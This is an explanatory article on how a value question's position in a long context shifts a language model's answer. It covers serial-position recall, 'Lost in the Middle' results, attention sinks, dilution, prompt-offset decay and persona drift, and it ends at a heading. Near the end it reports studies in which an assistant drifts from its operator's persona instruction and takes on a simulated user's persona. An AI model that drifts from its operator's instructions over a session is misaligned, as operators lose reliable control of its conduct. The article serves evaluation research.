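# How the position of a value question in a long context changes a language model's answer

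## What "position" means for a question embedded in a long context

A large language model writes by continuing a text. Its context, which can include the operator's instructions, the user's files and earlier replies, forms one sequence, and a question occupies some place in that sequence. Researchers who study a model's values, preferences or character can ask their questions in an otherwise empty context, or deep inside a document, a dialogue or a working session to see whether the answers hold. The answer may depend on where the question appears as well as on its content, and this dependence is called a position effect.

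The unit of length is the token, which is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark that the model handles as a single symbol. The context is all the tokens available when the model writes its next one, and the context window is the most tokens the model can take. Model families split text into tokens by different rules, so a distance in tokens is exact only within one family. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that its prompts of twenty short passages averaged 2,946 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3,465 for LongChat-13B, though the passages were the same.

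Suppose a town council runs an assistant on such a model. The operator writes a system prompt, standing instructions that normally come before anything the user types. It includes a persona instruction, which tells the model what character or values to express. In this case, the persona is a records clerk who is courteous but puts honesty before kindness. A user then pastes in the minutes of a long planning inquiry and asks for a summary. At some point during this work, a researcher inserts the question "Which matters more to you, honesty or kindness?"

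The inserted question is a value probe, a fixed question about values, preferences or character that a researcher places in other material to record the model's answer. The insertion point is where the researcher places it. Value probes differ from activation probes, which are directions in a model's internal activations that researchers use to estimate a state. The minutes are a real task for the user. They would be filler if the researcher had added them only for length or to give the model a competing task.

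### Position effects in recall

Psychologists measured position effects in human memory long before anyone could measure them in a language model. The standard reference is Bennet Murdock's experiment, published in 1962. According to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, Murdock divided 103 psychology students into six groups. Each group saw lists of a single length, between 10 and 40 words, at a rate of one word every one or two seconds. After each list, the students recalled as many words as they could, in any order.

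The result is a serial position curve: the probability of recall plotted against an item's place in the list. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a second paper called *Lost in the Middle*, set the human curve beside its counterpart in language models and give the definition

$$P(i) = \frac{R_{1,i} + R_{2,i} + \dots + R_{N,i}}{N}$$

Here $R_{n,i}$ is 1 if the item at position $i$ was recalled in trial $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of trials.

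Murdock's curve is high at both ends. The advantage of the first words (primacy) levelled off after three or four positions, and the advantage of the last words (recency) covered about eight. Recall of the words in between was low and flat. Tarnow's reanalysis, *The Atkinson-Shiffrin model is ill-defined...*, divided recall of the first word by recall of the worst-recalled middle word. The ratio ranged from 1.53 in the group with ten-word lists to 3.49 in the group with forty-word lists. The Computational Memory Lab's *Data Archive*, at the University of Pennsylvania, lists Murdock's data.

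The ratio also depended on how fast the words were presented. For lists of twenty words it was 2.4 at two seconds a word and 3.32 at one second, so a curve from one presentation rate cannot be used for another. In Tarnow's totals, students given one word a second recalled on average 6.8 words out of 20, 8.5 out of 30 and 8.1 out of 40. Doubling the list from 20 to 40 words added little more than one word to what they remembered, and most of the added words fell into the flat middle of the curve.

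Liu and colleagues found the first well-known analogue in language models. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and whose answers annotators had marked in Wikipedia. For each question they built a prompt of 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, the passages without the answer that a retrieval system ranked as most relevant to the question. The question came at the end of the prompt. They then varied the position of the passage with the answer, kept everything else the same, and counted a reply as correct if it contained one of the annotated answers.

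The table below shows accuracy with twenty passages. The last column gives the same model's accuracy with no passages, when it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

| Model | Answer in 1st passage | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
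| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, where it did slightly worse than with no passages. That result made the paper famous, but the other models' results were less dramatic. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points, and LongChat-13B did much better with the answer at the start and recovered only slightly at the end. "U-shaped" therefore describes the group only loosely. The size of mid-context neglect, the weaker use of material in the middle, depended heavily on the model.

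In a second task, Liu and colleagues used material with no meaning. They gave the models a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list, even though the task only required finding an exact match and copying the identifier paired with it.

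These results are from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a context window of about 4,000 tokens and Claude-1.3 had one of about 8,000, with a separate 100,000-token version. When a prompt fit in both the standard and extended versions of a model, the two scored almost the same. Researchers have since proposed several causes for the curve, including the fact that these models process text in one direction and the kinds of retrieval their training rewards.

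### Why a value probe needs a comparison

Murdock could set $R_{n,i}$ to 1 or 0 because he knew which words were on the list. Liu and colleagues could mark a reply wrong because an annotator had marked the right answer. They also had two baselines for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 56.1% with no passages and 88.3% with only the passage that held the answer. These baselines show that a score of 53.8% is worse than the model's score with no passages, even without results from another position.

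"Which matters more to you, honesty or kindness?" has no such key. A researcher can still average over runs. Let $C_{n,d}$ equal 1 if the model chooses honesty in run $n$, with the probe $d$ tokens after the persona instruction. The mean of $C_{n,d}$ is a perfectly good number, but it is the frequency of a choice, and no value of it is the correct one. Say the model chooses honesty in 60 of 100 runs after 30,000 tokens of planning minutes. That figure alone cannot tell anyone whether the minutes did anything. If the same model chose honesty in 95 of 100 runs when the probe came directly after the persona instruction, there is a shift of 35 points to explain. If it chose honesty in 61, there is probably nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

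For some purposes, the persona instruction can serve as the missing answer key. It ranks honesty first, so a reply of "kindness" is an error, and the probe becomes a test of whether the model still follows an instruction it received much earlier. This doesn't work when the context has no persona instruction, or when the instruction doesn't cover the value in question. Also, a model that drops the clerk's character and answers as it would have without a system prompt has stopped following the instruction, but the score doesn't show whether that answer is closer to the model's own values or further from them.

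A value shift shows only as a difference between two measurements, so interpreting it depends on what else differed between them. In the example, "the probe came later" covers three differences: the answer after the minutes was further from the persona instruction than the earlier one, its context was much longer, and it followed a lot of text about planning officials who may or may not have been honest.

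### Five lengths that fix a position

Splitting the context into parts makes the vague word "later" precise. Let $L$ be the number of tokens in the context at the moment when the model begins its answer. If the context contains one persona instruction and, somewhere after it, one value probe, then

$$L = u + p + d + q + a$$

with the parts in the order in which they stand:

- $u$ is the text before the persona instruction, for instance general rules from the operator or descriptions of tools;
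- $p$ is the persona instruction itself;
- $d$ is the distance from the instruction, counted from the end of the persona instruction to the start of the probe;
- $q$ is the probe, including any directions about the form of the answer;
- $a$ is the text between the end of the probe and the start of the answer.

The equation holds by definition. It is useful because it requires a complete description of an experiment. For example, "We asked the question at 32,000 tokens" leaves four of the five lengths unspecified.

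For the records clerk, let the operator's general rules take 200 tokens and the persona instruction 300. The honesty question is short, but with a request for a one-word answer and the formatting that marks a new message it might take 40. Five arrangements then look like this:

| Arrangement | $u$ | $p$ | $d$ | $q$ | $a$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Probe directly after the persona instruction | 200 | 300 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 540 |
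| B. Probe halfway through the work, answer at once | 200 | 300 | 15,000 | 40 | 0 | 15,540 |
| C. Probe at the end of the work, answer at once | 200 | 300 | 31,460 | 40 | 0 | 32,000 |
| D. Probe halfway through, answer at the end | 200 | 300 | 15,000 | 40 | 16,460 | 32,000 |
| E. Persona instruction halfway through, probe at the end | 16,000 | 300 | 15,660 | 40 | 0 | 32,000 |

Changing one term of the equation always changes at least one other. From A to C, the distance from the instruction and the length of the context both rise by 31,460 tokens. They must rise together when the other parts are fixed, which limits how well an experiment of this kind can separate their effects. From C to E, the total stays at 32,000 tokens and the distance falls by half, but only because 15,800 tokens have moved ahead of the persona instruction.

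The same quantities describe what Liu and colleagues varied, if the passage with the answer takes the place of the persona instruction and their question takes the place of the probe. A passage took roughly 147 tokens in the count for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so with the answer in tenth place $u$ was around 1,300 tokens and $d$ around 1,500, while $a$ was zero and $L$ stayed near 2,900. They moved the passage with the answer and always kept the question at the end. The closest counterpart in work on values is therefore a change from C to E, which moves the persona instruction. Their curve is not direct evidence that a model neglects a *question* in the middle of a context, because they never put the question only there.

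Researchers have to count the tokens the model actually received, because some chat and agent software drops or summarises old text when a session nears the window limit. A session with 60,000 tokens of history may then reach the model as 20,000, with $u$ and $d$ different from what the researcher planned.

### In-place and deferred answers

Arrangements B and D are different experiments, even though they have the same insertion point and both fit the loose description "a probe in the middle of the session".

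In B the model gives an in-place answer, meaning that it replies immediately after the probe. Most of this research concerns decoder-only models, which process text from left to right, so the processing of each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model in B answers before it receives the second half of the planning minutes, so apart from chance in the sampling, its answer will be the same whether the session stops there or continues for another 16,460 tokens.

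An in-place probe is therefore always the most recent text in the context. The share of the context that lies before the probe, $(u + p + d)/L$, is 99.9% in C, 99.7% in B, and 93% even in A, which has hardly any text. A researcher who asks the clerk's question in place at ten points of a session is testing it at the end of ten contexts of increasing length, not at the beginning, middle and end of one context. "Middle of the session" means only that more text came before the probe than at the start of the session, and less than at the end. In all ten cases, the probe has whatever benefit recency brings. Other material can end up in the middle of the context, such as a persona instruction with a long text in front of it, as in E.

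In D, the model answers only after reading more text that follows the probe. The researcher might put the question between two chapters of the minutes and ask the model to answer it after the summary, with 48% of the context before the probe and 51% after it. Because the probe is in the middle, mid-context neglect can affect the question as well as the instruction. The model may overlook the question, or the later chapters may influence its answer more than the question's wording does because they are more recent.

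Deferral also changes how the model reads the text that follows. A decoder-only model can take the probe into account only when processing the minutes that come after it. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this by putting the question both before and after the material. In the task with random identifiers, every model became almost perfect, and the extended version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose worst score with 300 pairs had been 45.6%, reached 100%. With the Wikipedia passages, the curve hardly changed. The experiment shows that an early question can help a model to read, but because the prompts still ended with a copy of the question, it doesn't show how a model treats a question that appears only once, far from the end.

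Memory research has a similar pair of conditions. Simply Psychology reports a 1966 experiment in which Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz showed army recruits lists of 15 words. The recruits recalled the words either immediately or after counting aloud for 10 or 30 seconds. Counting for 30 seconds eliminated the recency effect but barely affected recall of words from the beginning and middle of the list. The counting corresponds to $a$ because it is filler between the material and the response. The parallel is limited because the recruits could no longer see the list, whereas a model can still access every token in its context window.

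Models that write out their reasoning before they reply are a borderline case. Even if the experimenter asked for an in-place answer, several hundred tokens of the model's own text can come between the probe and the reply. These tokens belong in $a$. Unlike the 16,460 tokens in D, the model wrote them in response to the probe and they are probably about it, so it makes sense to record them separately from text that someone else inserted.

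Deferring the answer separates two distances: from the persona instruction to the question, and from the instruction to the start of the answer. The second distance is $d + q + a$ tokens, which is 31,500 in both C and D. These two arrangements have the same instruction, total length and point of answering, and differ only in where the question appears. In both B and C, the question is the last thing the model reads, but the amount of text before it differs.

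## Why the start and end of a context carry more weight, and how a prompt's influence shrinks

Most large language models are transformers, which represent each token by a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and update it in a series of layers. Attention is the only step in which one token's hidden state can affect another's. A persona instruction can therefore affect an answer 30,000 tokens later only through attention, either directly or through the tokens in between.

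Each layer has several attention heads, which run the same procedure with different learned numbers. For the token at position $i$, a head works as follows:

1. It computes a query from the token's own state, and a key and a value from the state of every token it can draw on.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scaled by a constant. The result is a score $s_{ij}$ (also called a logit), which is high when the token at position $j$ matches the query.
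3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

4. It averages the values using these weights. The layer then adds the heads' output to the token's existing state, and this addition is called a residual connection.

The sum stops at $k = i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The weights are never zero and always add up to 1. With three tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 97 more tokens with a score of 0 lowers the first token's weight to 7%, because the denominator grows while that token's score stays at 2.

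### Why early tokens gain influence

The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is available to every position and the last only to itself. In a single layer with equal attention scores, the final token still gives every position the same weight. Stacking layers changes this because, from the second layer on, the middle tokens already contain information from the first token, so a token that draws on them takes in the first token again.

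The table shows the effect with three tokens. It gives each token's share of token 3's final state when all scores are equal. In the three columns on the right, each layer keeps half of a token's previous state and takes the other half from attention, as a simple stand-in for the residual connection.

| Layers | Attention only: token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | With residual: token 1 | token 2 | token 3 |
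|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% | 45% | 25% | 30% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the trend on the left continues as attention layers are added, with the first token's share approaching 100% whatever the text. Real models don't behave this way, and the columns on the right suggest why. The residual connection preserves the last token's own state, so both ends keep a larger share than the middle.

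Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the same model for long contexts. With attention only, the influence of a token at relative position $x$ (near 0 at the start, 1 at the end) after $H$ layers is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

which is flat for one layer and rises steeply towards the start for more. The residual connection adds a spike at the very last token. Chowdhury then took a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, gave it 2,048 tokens, and measured how much a small change at each position altered the final state. The curve was U-shaped and its rank correlation with the formula was 0.99, although the model had never seen any text. After ordinary training the U-shape remained, with added spikes. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes fell at the joins.

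This explanation has limits. Chowdhury measured sensitivity, which by the paper's own account doesn't directly show whether a model retrieves a fact. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) states that masking and residual connections have not been proved to make models neglect the middle of a context in every case. Still, *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) compared a calculation of this kind with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Once the calculation included residual connections whose strength varied by layer, its average error was about 85% smaller than with attention alone.

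Trained models also have attention sinks, tokens that receive a large weight in many heads regardless of their content. A head's weights must add up to 1, so when no token is a good match, the weight still has to go somewhere, usually to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues found a model with 15 billion parameters put 46.7% of its attention on the first token on average, and 83% in one layer. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding an artificial sink to each head as an alternative to the first token. The artificial sink took over much of the weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

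The first token, which acts as the attention sink, is normally a marker for the beginning of the text and has no meaning of its own. The weight on that marker does not go to the persona instruction a few tokens later, so the sink is not an advantage for the system prompt, though it is easily mistaken for one.

### Why recent tokens gain influence

The scores in step 2 compare content, so models also need a way to represent token order. Many use a relative position encoding, which makes the score depend on the distance between two tokens. One kind, the decay mask, subtracts a fixed amount $m$ from the score for every token of distance, so the weight at distance $d$ falls in proportion to $e^{-md}$. With $m = 0.01$, a token 100 places back has 37% of the weight it would have without the mask, and a token 1,000 places back has 0.005%.

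Rotary encoding (RoPE) is more common, and its decay is much gentler. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the score depends on the difference between the angles. Wu and colleagues showed that the slowly rotating parts make the weight fall roughly as $e^{-c d^2 \theta^2}$, where $d$ is the distance in tokens and $\theta$ is about 1/10,000 per token. If $c$ is 1, a token 1,000 places back keeps 99% of its weight, and one 10,000 places back keeps 37%.

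Adding layers counteracts both encodings by shifting influence towards the start of the context. For a decay mask, Wu and colleagues put the distance with the greatest combined influence at $H/(e^m - 1)$, where $H$ is the number of layers and $m$ is the strength of the decay. With $m = 0.01$, that is about 2,400 tokens back in a 24-layer model and 4,800 in a 48-layer model. A stronger decay moves the peak towards the end of the context.

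They tested this on small attention-only networks that saw eight labelled items and had to give the label of a ninth, which matched one of them. When the position of the matching item was random in training, deeper networks favoured early items more, and both position encodings reduced that preference. A U-shape appeared only when the training data put the matching item at either the first or the last position and the network had a position encoding. Chowdhury found a U-shape in the sensitivity of untrained models, but the accuracy of these small networks at each position depended on where the matching item had appeared in training.

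### A U-shape from two training tasks

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, whose recall formula the previous section borrowed, ran an experiment on training demands. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from random weights, making 25 passes through 100,000 lists of 64 nouns. The free recall task required the model to output the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. The running span task required only the last $n$ words, with $n$ between 1 and 7. A third set of models had to do both tasks on the same list.

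Models trained only on free recall remembered words almost perfectly at every position. The only sign of primacy was that they tended to begin their output with the first words. Training only on running span, which tests the last few words, produced recency, as expected. When trained on both tasks, the two GPT-2 models showed the U-shaped curve in free recall. Llama-3.2 1B still recalled almost every word, and the only change was that it now began its output at either end of the list. A second set of experiments, in which models filled in missing symbols from a sequence, gave the same pattern, again with a much shallower curve for Llama.

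Recency follows directly from the running span task, which needs only the latest words, but free recall rewards all positions equally, so the primacy must have another cause. To find it, the researchers trained two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every token draw on every other in both directions, had a flat curve and began its output anywhere in the list. When the researchers disrupted the attention layers with strong sinks, the U-shape disappeared in the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, and recall fell across the whole list. Performance on running span did not change significantly.

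The account is persuasive for word lists, and it explains how two models with similar architectures can have different curves. The experiment measured recall of nouns, not values or character. If the account also applies to persona instructions, the effect of distance would depend partly on how often training rewarded a model for using an early instruction late in a long session, which can't be determined from the architecture.

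### Models that carry a running state

Some models replace attention, wholly or partly, with a state of fixed size that they update at every token. In these state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, the update is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, $h_t$ is the state, and $A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains. A token's contribution is multiplied by another $A$ at each later token, so recency is built in. A channel of the state that keeps 99% at each step retains 37% of a contribution after 100 tokens and practically nothing after 1,000. One that keeps 99.99% still has 90% after 1,000.

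Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found channels of the second kind. They gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short facts about invented pairs of people and asked it to complete one of them. Accuracy was highest for facts at the start and end of the list. Blocking the first fact from the channels with the longest memory sharply reduced recall of that fact, while blocking the same number of random channels made little difference. Adding random tokens between the list and the question reduced accuracy at every position and hurt the most recent facts most, much as counting aloud did in the experiment with army recruits.

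*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) also reports a sink-like concentration on the first token in Mamba, which grows with depth. Mamba has no attention layers, so the start of a context can carry more weight even without attention.

A result in *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, October 2026) points the other way. The paper repeated the passage test of Liu and colleagues with 800 questions and ten passages, placing the answer at each of the ten positions in turn. It measured primacy as accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency as accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. The models had 2.7 to 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on the same corpus.

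| Model | Primacy (points) | 95% interval | Recency (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Pythia) | +5.2 | 3.2 to 7.2 | +7.5 | 5.4 to 9.7 |
| State-space (Mamba) | −0.1 | −1.6 to 1.4 | +7.7 | 5.8 to 9.7 |
| State-space (Mamba-2) | −1.8 | −3.4 to −0.3 | +10.5 | 8.6 to 12.4 |

All three favoured the end, but only the transformer favoured the start. The closest comparison doesn't settle whether attention explains this difference. It used two 8-billion-parameter models with the same data, tokenizer and depth, but one had some attention layers added. Primacy was 1.9 points higher in that model, but the interval, from −0.6 to 4.4, includes zero. The disagreement with Airlangga and colleagues may come from the task, since one group asked for an exact lookup in a list of tiny facts and the other for an answer from ordinary prose.

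The position of the question mattered at least as much as the architecture. On 200 questions, a state-space model with the question after the passages had no primacy and a recency of 7 points. With the question both before and after, primacy rose to 10.3 points. With the question only before the passages, primacy was 2 points and recency fell to 1. A plausible reason is that seeing the question first helps the model select what to keep, since its fixed-size state must discard most of what it reads, but Behera and colleagues claim no mechanism. In the transformer, changing the prompt template cut primacy from 7 points to 0.5.

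A position curve measured on one model or layout therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested question answering with images and retrieved text and found no recency effect: accuracy was 45.2% with the evidence first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it at the end. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) collects similar disagreements, including work by Veseli and colleagues in which recency became dominant as inputs grew longer.

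### Dilution

The mechanisms so far concern where text stands. A persona instruction can also lose weight simply because there is more text. Suppose every token has the same score. A prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ other tokens then has the share

$$\frac{P}{P+t}$$

of the attention in a single layer. This decline is called dilution. Equal scores are unrealistic, because a head can match the prompt better than the filler. If every prompt token scores $b$ higher, the share becomes $Pe^b/(Pe^b+t)$. The table shows both cases for a prompt of 500 tokens.

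| Tokens after the prompt | Equal scores | Prompt tokens score 3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 95% |
| 9,500 | 5% | 51% |
| 49,500 | 1% | 17% |

A better match delays dilution but doesn't stop it. To keep a 50% share at 49,500 tokens, the advantage would have to reach 4.6 and then keep growing with the logarithm of the length. A longer prompt increases the share in proportion to the prompt's length. At 49,500 tokens, 500 tokens of instructions have a 1% share, and about 2,600 would have 5%.

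Dilution depends on how much other text is in the context. If all tokens have equal attention scores, it doesn't matter whether that text comes before or after the instruction. The records clerk's persona instruction was 300 tokens long, so its share of attention is 56% in a 540-token context (arrangement A) and 0.9% in a 32,000-token context, whether it is at the start (C) or halfway through (E). If the model answers the same value probe differently in C and E, this simple form of dilution can't explain the difference, but position encodings, the causal mask or the content near the instruction could.

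### How fast a prompt's trace fades inside a model

Attention weights show how much a token could contribute, not what the prompt changes in the model. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measures that change directly. The title refers to black holes, which retain almost nothing about the matter that formed them.

If two prompts each lead a model to write its own text, a later difference in its hidden states could come from the prompts or from the two texts. Xiang therefore put the same human-written continuation after both prompts. Any difference that remains must then come from the prompts. Xiang calls it the prompt offset,

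$$\Delta_l(t) = h_l(\text{prompt B} + \text{continuation}, t) - h_l(\text{prompt A} + \text{continuation}, t)$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, at $t$ tokens into the continuation. The main measure averages the offset over eight continuations, which keeps the part that doesn't depend on the particular text.

The prompts were mostly sentences of about 26 tokens. Xiang used 100 pairs in each of four groups: sentences that differed in one word, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences. The continuations came from Wikipedia articles. Xiang followed Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters for 1,024 tokens, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters for 2,048 tokens.

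The offset shrank roughly as a power of the distance, $t^{-\alpha}$. Pure dilution gives $\alpha = 1$ once the continuation is much longer than the prompt. The table shows the measured values of $\alpha$, averaged over the four groups.

| Model | First layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Last layer, untrained | Last layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
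| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | 0.95 | not measured | 0.55 |

Beyond the first layers, trained models mostly had exponents between 0.55 and 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a continuation ten times as long leaves $10^{-0.6}$, or about 25%, of the offset. Over the range of the Pythia measurements, from 16 to 1,024 tokens, about 8% remains. Under a power law, the prompt's influence never reaches zero. Most of the loss occurs in the first thousand tokens, and each further tenfold increase in length removes the same fraction of what is left.

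Training made the offset fade faster. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, making the continuation ten times longer left about 66% of the offset with random weights and 26% after training. The size of the original difference had almost no effect on how fast the offset faded. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, the decay exponent was 0.69 for a change of one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. If that held for personas, a more extreme persona would leave a larger offset at every distance, but the offset would shrink at the same rate.

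### Direct and relayed influence

A prompt can influence a late token by two paths. On the direct path, the token takes information from the prompt itself. On the relay path, it takes information from a continuation token that already carries information from the prompt. The first layer has no relay path, because the continuation tokens start out identical whichever of the two prompts comes before them.

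In the untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the late offset from the second layer on, and it barely decayed in the deeper layers. That is why the exponents in the last layers of untrained models are so low. Training weakened relay early, between steps 128 and 512 (roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens). Attention sinks formed only after step 1,000, so they can't have started the change in this model. In the fully trained model, the two paths partly cancelled each other at late positions, and Xiang warns against interpreting their separate rates.

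To test whether dilution causes the decay, Xiang cancelled it. The intervention added $\log\frac{q+1}{P}$ to the score of each prompt token except the first, for a query at position $q$ (counted from zero). This is the growing advantage that dilution calls for: with otherwise equal scores, it keeps the prompt's share near one half however long the text becomes. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. The results for the trained Pythia-160m were:

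| Boost | $\alpha$, layer 6 | $\alpha$, layer 11 | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | none |
| Half strength, on the prompt | 0.31 | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| Full strength, on the prompt | 0.11 | 0.25 | 16.1% |
| Full strength, on the placebo text | 0.34 | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the last column shows how much the intervention harmed the model's predictions. Boosting the prompt slowed the decay far more than the placebo did. The placebo also had some effect, probably because the first tokens after a prompt carry some of its influence forward. A stronger boost, fitted to each head, stopped the decay completely but raised perplexity by at least 140%, which makes the altered model hard to compare with the original. Dilution seems to be necessary for the decay in these networks, but it is still unclear whether it fully explains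 the decay in trained ones.

Xiang also tested whether the boost helped models follow a system instruction to answer only in French. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, the half-strength boost raised the share of replies entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In eight-turn conversations with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 78% stayed in French without a boost, compared with 84% and 91% at two boost strengths, though each condition had only 32 conversations. A constant boost did about as well as one that grew with length, so the benefit came from the extra attention to the instruction. The boost also made the larger model talk more about the instruction itself. In forced long replies, the share that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

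### How far these measurements reach

Xiang proves that, under certain conditions, the offset shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$ multiplied by powers of $\log t$. The theorem doesn't explain the measured exponents. In the early layers of the trained Pythia-160m, scores differ so much between tokens that, for a 26-token prompt, the bound would become informative only after hundreds of millions of tokens. The exponents therefore rest only on measurements over a few thousand tokens at most, and extending them to a session of 50,000 tokens is a guess. In the trained Qwen models, the decay slowed towards the end of the measured range, which is one reason for caution.

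The work is also a preprint by a single independent researcher, who ran the experiments on a laptop. The largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, and the models used to estimate the exponents were not trained for dialogue. Xiang notes that such training could change how quickly a system prompt loses influence.

The exponents may also not carry over to value probes because the Wikipedia continuations never called for the prompt, so there was little to make a head match it. "Which matters more to you, honesty or kindness?" shares its key words with the clerk's persona instruction, and a head that matches on content can give those few tokens a high score even from far away. The instruction's trace may nearly disappear from the states of the planning minutes and then return when the question comes. How much of it returns has to be measured, since the size of the offset before the question doesn't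 determine it. The size of the offset also doesn't determine how much the answer changes, because a slight difference can decide the choice when the model is nearly indifferent between honesty and kindness, and a large one may not change a strong preference.

### Memory in the hidden state and memory in the text

In dialogue experiments, personas weaken within a few rounds, yet some persist much longer than the decay of the prompt offset would suggest. This may be because the model's own replies sustain them. A model told to play a courteous clerk writes courteous replies, which stay in the context and probably make its later replies courteous too. By then, the persona instruction itself may contribute very little.

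Xiang tested this by letting the models write freely after each prompt, 32 times per prompt. He then used a simple classifier to identify which of two prompts had come before a short stretch of the generated text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still detect the prompt's language, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where chance was 50%. The language remained detectable because each new sentence followed sentences already written in it. When the same text followed both prompts, the offset between an English prompt and its French translation decayed about as fast as the offset from a single changed word. These were early runs with only three scenes.

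Text does not always preserve the original language either. In each scene, between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 runs switched language partway through, mostly to Chinese. After a switch, the recent text supports the new language, so the same process that kept the run in its original language can keep it in the new one.

This suggests that some parts of the clerk persona should last longer than others. Courtesy shows in nearly every sentence the model writes, but the rule that honesty comes before kindness shows only when the two conflict, which may never happen in a summary of planning minutes. A model could therefore sound exactly like the clerk after 30,000 tokens while the rule still depends entirely on a few tokens at the start of the context.

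The choice of filler matters for the same reason. If the researcher pastes in 31,460 tokens of minutes before the value probe, the model has written nothing in the clerk's voice, and only the persona instruction can establish the character. If the same number of tokens consists of a conversation in which the clerk has answered forty questions, those replies help establish it too. Xiang's design lets a researcher separate the two influences by keeping the forty replies fixed, replacing the persona instruction with one that puts kindness first, and asking the probe again. Any difference between the answers is due to the instruction. If each persona writes its own forty replies, the difference also includes the influence of those replies.

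## Stated traits far from the persona instruction

In a long dialogue, most of the text between the persona instruction and the next question is conversation, much of it written by the model. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how a persona changes over such a dialogue.

The researchers had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. One copy played the user and the other was the assistant under test, and each had its own system prompt. They wrote 100 system prompts, each with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For example, one system prompt was an instruction to always reply in French. Its probe question was what the model does in London as a tourist, and the program estimated how much of the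 answer was in French.

After each dialogue ended, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with the probe and let the assistant answer again. The dialogue never contained the probe, so the answer to it at round two could not influence the answer at round five.

Averaged over 200 random pairs of system prompts, the assistant's score on the probe for its own system prompt fell within the eight rounds. When Li and colleagues used the probe for the *user's* system prompt instead, the assistant's score rose, which means it was taking on the persona of the chatbot playing the user. This imitation can't be the whole cause of the drop, because the assistant's own persona also weakened when the simulated user had no persona.

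The experiment measured instruction following more than character, because only one of the five kinds of system prompt described a character. The others specified a language, an answer format, a way of answering multiple-choice questions, or facts to remember. The distances were also short, since LLaMA2 models can take only 4,096 tokens.

### The attention explanation

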